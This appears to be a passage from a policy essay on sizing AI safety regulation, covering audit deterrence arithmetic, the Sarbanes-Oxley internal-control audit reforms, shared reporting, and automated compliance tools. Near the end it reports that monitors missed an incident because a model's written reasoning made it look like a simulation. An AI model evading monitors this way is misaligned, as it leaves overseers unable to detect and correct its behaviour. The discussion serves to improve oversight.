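Audits also work on people who never get one. If an audit catches a cheat with probability a, the penalty is F and cheating gains G, a company that cares only about money complies when

a × F ≥ G.

Suppose that skipping some promised tests would let a developer release a month early and earn $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million couldn't deter this even if detection were certain. In the EU, a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, so a one-in-twelve chance of detection would be enough to deter it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a company's other losses to the fine. In the California example, lawsuits and lost customers would have to cost at least $49 million to deter the developer, even with certain detection. That is possible for a company whose customers buy its models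 partly because they trust it.

Companies also differ in how much they have to lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proves that when an auditor checks everybody at the same rate, deterring everyone is worthwhile only if audits cost almost nothing. At a 10% audit rate, a $5 million gain from cheating tempts every company that would lose less than $50 million if caught. Tolerating a few cheats makes sense for most rules, but even one could be too many where the harm is catastrophic. Regulators should therefore more often audit companies with little to lose, such as start-ups that are running out of money.

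Raising the fine may achieve less than expected. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties", in which a larger penalty leads auditors to audit less and the compliance rate ends up depending only on the auditors' incentives. When a heavy fine deters most companies from cheating, auditors find little and audit less, until cheating becomes worthwhile again. Researchers dispute how far this holds when the same parties interact repeatedly. A law can avoid the problem by setting a fixed audit rate instead of leaving it to the auditor.

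Deterrence also fails for rare catastrophes. A fine can't deter a mistake that nobody knows about, like the filter gap, although it can make a company look harder for such mistakes. And a company can't pay more than it is worth, so the penalty stops rising with the damage in the largest disasters, where deterrence matters most.

### How the United States resized its audits of financial controls

The US government has cut back a large compliance mandate at least once without abolishing it. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal controls (the procedures that keep the accounts accurate) and requires larger companies to hire an independent auditor to examine them too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors, wrote the first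 standard for these audits in 2004.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes that standard as 161 pages of dense technical language. It blames regulators who feared looking lax and auditors who feared lawsuits, motives similar to those that led drug companies to over-check their trials. But a PCAOB board member, in the *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, credited the audits and managers' own assessments with leading companies to correct thousands of previously undetected deficiencies.

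The board replaced the standard in 2007. According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Approving Proposed Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007), auditors no longer had to evaluate managers' process for assessing controls, and they could use what they had learned in earlier years. They could choose which sites to test based on risk instead of trying to cover most of the business, and they were to do less work at small, simple companies.

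Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, surveyed financial executives at affected companies and found that the average yearly cost of compliance fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, or 19%, and the median by 13% (SEC 2009). The largest cost was companies' own staff time. Compliance gets cheaper with practice anyway, but companies in their second year under the new standard also spent less than companies in their second year under the old one. The fall wasn't statistically significant for the smallest companies. An industry survey put the fall in Section 404 costs at 41% in 2007, but Treasury & Risk (2008) noted that other increases more than offset the drop in what auditors charged for the work.

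The evidence on quality is mostly reassuring:

- Wang and Zhou (2012), in *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5 on Audit Fees*, found lower fees and no evidence of worse audits.
- Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*, found that fees rose with a client's fraud risk under the 2007 standard but not under the 2004 one, which suggests that auditors had started to put their effort where it was needed.
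- Johnson, Reichelt and Soileau (2020), in *The Impact of PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 5, the PCAOB Inspection Regime*, found lower fees and better audits at the companies covered. But stricter inspections and a recession arrived at about the same time, and quality also rose at small companies that the new standard didn't directly affect.

But some auditors had cut too much. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Finds Problems with Audits of Internal Controls* reports that in 46 of 309 audits (15%) that inspectors examined in 2010, the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the controls. All of these audits came under the new standard, so the figure can't show whether such lapses had become more common.

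The savings didn't last for everyone. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, McCallen and three colleagues compare companies just above and just below the size at which the auditor's check becomes compulsory. Between 2004 and 2015, audit fees were about 50% higher for companies subject to the check. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010 but returned to its early level from 2011, after regulators again focused on how auditors tested controls. The researchers found no sign that the check made these companies' accounts more reliable. Commenters had warned the SEC in 2007 that auditors would have little reason to change unless inspectors changed too. Anyone who lightens a duty on AI developers should expect the same and rewrite the inspectors' instructions along with the rule.

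Congress exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's check in 2010. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption. Among 100 companies that had to correct their accounts, 73% of the exempt ones reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. The gap may reflect a benefit from the audits, but in a sample this small it could easily be due to chance.

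### One file, expiry dates and separate staff

If several regulators accept the same document, a developer has to write it only once. The state laws already allow for this in part. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois will let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency must list the qualifying federal rules, which must be at least as strict as the state's. Without that minimum, developers would comply with whichever rule required least. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already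 use.

A common form for incident reports would save little time. If the invented developer reports five incidents a year to four authorities, and adapting each report takes eight hours per extra authority, a common form saves 120 hours, or 0.2% of its safety staff's time. A common audit would save far more. By the previous section's estimates, each deep review that two regulators share would save the developer about 330 hours and evaluators about 1,100 hours. However, sharing a review removes the second check. If an audit catches a given flaw 80% of the time, at least one of two independent audits would catch it 96% of the time. Regulators could divide topics between them and accept each other's audits, freeing evaluators to examine risks that nobody has reviewed.

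An expiry date forces somebody to ask whether a rule still works. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a proposed three-year ban on states regulating the development of AI models. Three years would be short for judging a reporting duty. Even if each of six half-yearly reports had a 39% chance of changing something, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did. Renewals can also become box-checking, as renewals of federal forms often have. Expiry dates are therefore safer for details, such as the named tests, intervals and forms, than for the duty to report. The regulator could make renewal depend on the measured hours spent complying and a list of what that work found.

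Another remedy is to pay for compliance staff separately. A law could require the kind of minimum staffing that Williams and Freund suggested for Anthropic. At the hypothetical developer, new staff could take over the half of the work that doesn't need a specialist, but the specialists would still spend 13% of their time on periodic reports. Capability researchers could take on some of that reporting, since they ran the training and know much of what a report has to explain.

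*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) addresses the related question of whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In its baseline, taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they can use the compute that capability research frees once it has finished. If they can't, taking it from capability research sacrifices less. Safety compute also does more good early, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. The model's inputs are assumptions about risk, and a company can move chips much faster than it can train an expert, but the same question applies to staff. A company that must write more reports can take the people from product or capability work, but unless the rule addresses staffing, it can also take them from safety work.

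### Automated compliance

O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, who wrote *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose "automatability triggers", clauses that bring a law into force only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their sample clause belongs to a law on exporting the weights of models that help amateurs engineer pathogens. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found a tool that could tell which models the law covered, with error rates of at most 1% in each direction and a price of at most $10,000 per model. (They give the figures only as illustrations.)

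If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, even a tool that accurate would flag about 10 harmless ones along with nearly all the dangerous ones, and a person would have to sort them. There would be about a one-in-ten chance that it had missed at least one dangerous model. O'Keefe and Frazier also accept that the danger might arrive before the tool, in which case the law would take effect too late. That is a strong reason not to use triggers for the most capable models. Triggers would work better for extending existing duties to smaller developers, who could least afford to comply by hand.

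Neither sampling nor a team of human reviewers could have replaced Anthropic's automated search of 481 million transcripts for incidents. At five minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 21,000 people a full year. Reading only the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged for Claude to review would have taken 400 people a full year.

It is harder to know what the search missed. A search that caught only 80% of such incidents would still have found all four known ones 41% of the time, so there may be a few more that nobody has seen. When Anthropic tested some newer monitors on the known incidents, the monitors missed the one Anthropic considered most concerning, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the incident as a simulation. A developer can measure such failures by planting fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. This takes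 few hours, and a regulator that accepts automated checks should require it.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, set out what software would need to judge whether an AI system complies with the law. They consider a false finding of compliance especially harmful because it stops anyone from fixing the problem, as the Nimrod safety case did. They point out that the software can be no better than its inputs, and that nobody has worked out how to verify information from an untrusted source without seeing the underlying material. A developer could therefore hide something simply by leaving it out of the data.

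Alan Rozenshtein raised a similar worry with O'Keefe and Frazier, that once companies know what the software measures, they may satisfy the software and not the purpose of the law. Frazier answered that companies would have little incentive to do so, because the proposal doesn't reward them for a good result. But the paper also suggests that firms using approved tools might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied, and either would be a reward. Safe harbours of this kind should wait until somebody has tested the tools against companies trying to fool them.

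### Who does the sizing, and what it leaves out

This arithmetic risks letting developers size their own duties. They hold the data on hours and have an interest in exaggerating them, and Anthropic has loosened its own requirements more than once when it was close to having to meet them. Regulators can limit the problem by having developers supply time records, which an evaluator could include in the sampled checks, while the regulator or an outside body estimates how often a duty changes decisions. Sponsors of drug trials already have to defend their own choices to an inspector under E6(R3).

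Some conclusions also hold even if the stated hours are greatly exaggerated. For the hypothetical developer, a full report on every minor version would fail the test unless it took less than a seventh of the stated hours. A much smaller error could change the result for the company-wide report, so its hours are more important to verify.

The other objection is that hours are easy to count and prevented harm is not, so any such calculation favours cutting. Evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley suggests this is right, although GAO found that even the costs are hard to separate from ordinary business spending. In the SEC's survey, 73% of executives said compliance had improved their internal controls, yet most of those who answered an optional question thought the costs outweighed the benefits. SEC staff also interviewed 30 people who use companies' accounts, such as lenders and investors, and they generally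 found the disclosures beneficial. The companies, not the investors, paid for the audits, so a regulator who asks only the companies will hear mostly about the costs.

Counting changed decisions has the same bias, since it misses problems that people fix or avoid creating because they know a report is due. A regulator can still work out how large that effect would have to be. If the invented developer's company-wide reports took three times the stated hours, two a year would use 12,000 hours. Ordinary testing would find 0.6 serious problems in that time, while the reports would change 0.3 decisions. The reports would match testing if the prospect of writing them prevented one more serious problem about every three years. That seems plausible, given Karnofsky's account of how the Safeguards Report discouraged colleagues from loosening a filter. A company could log such occasions as easily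 as it logs hours.
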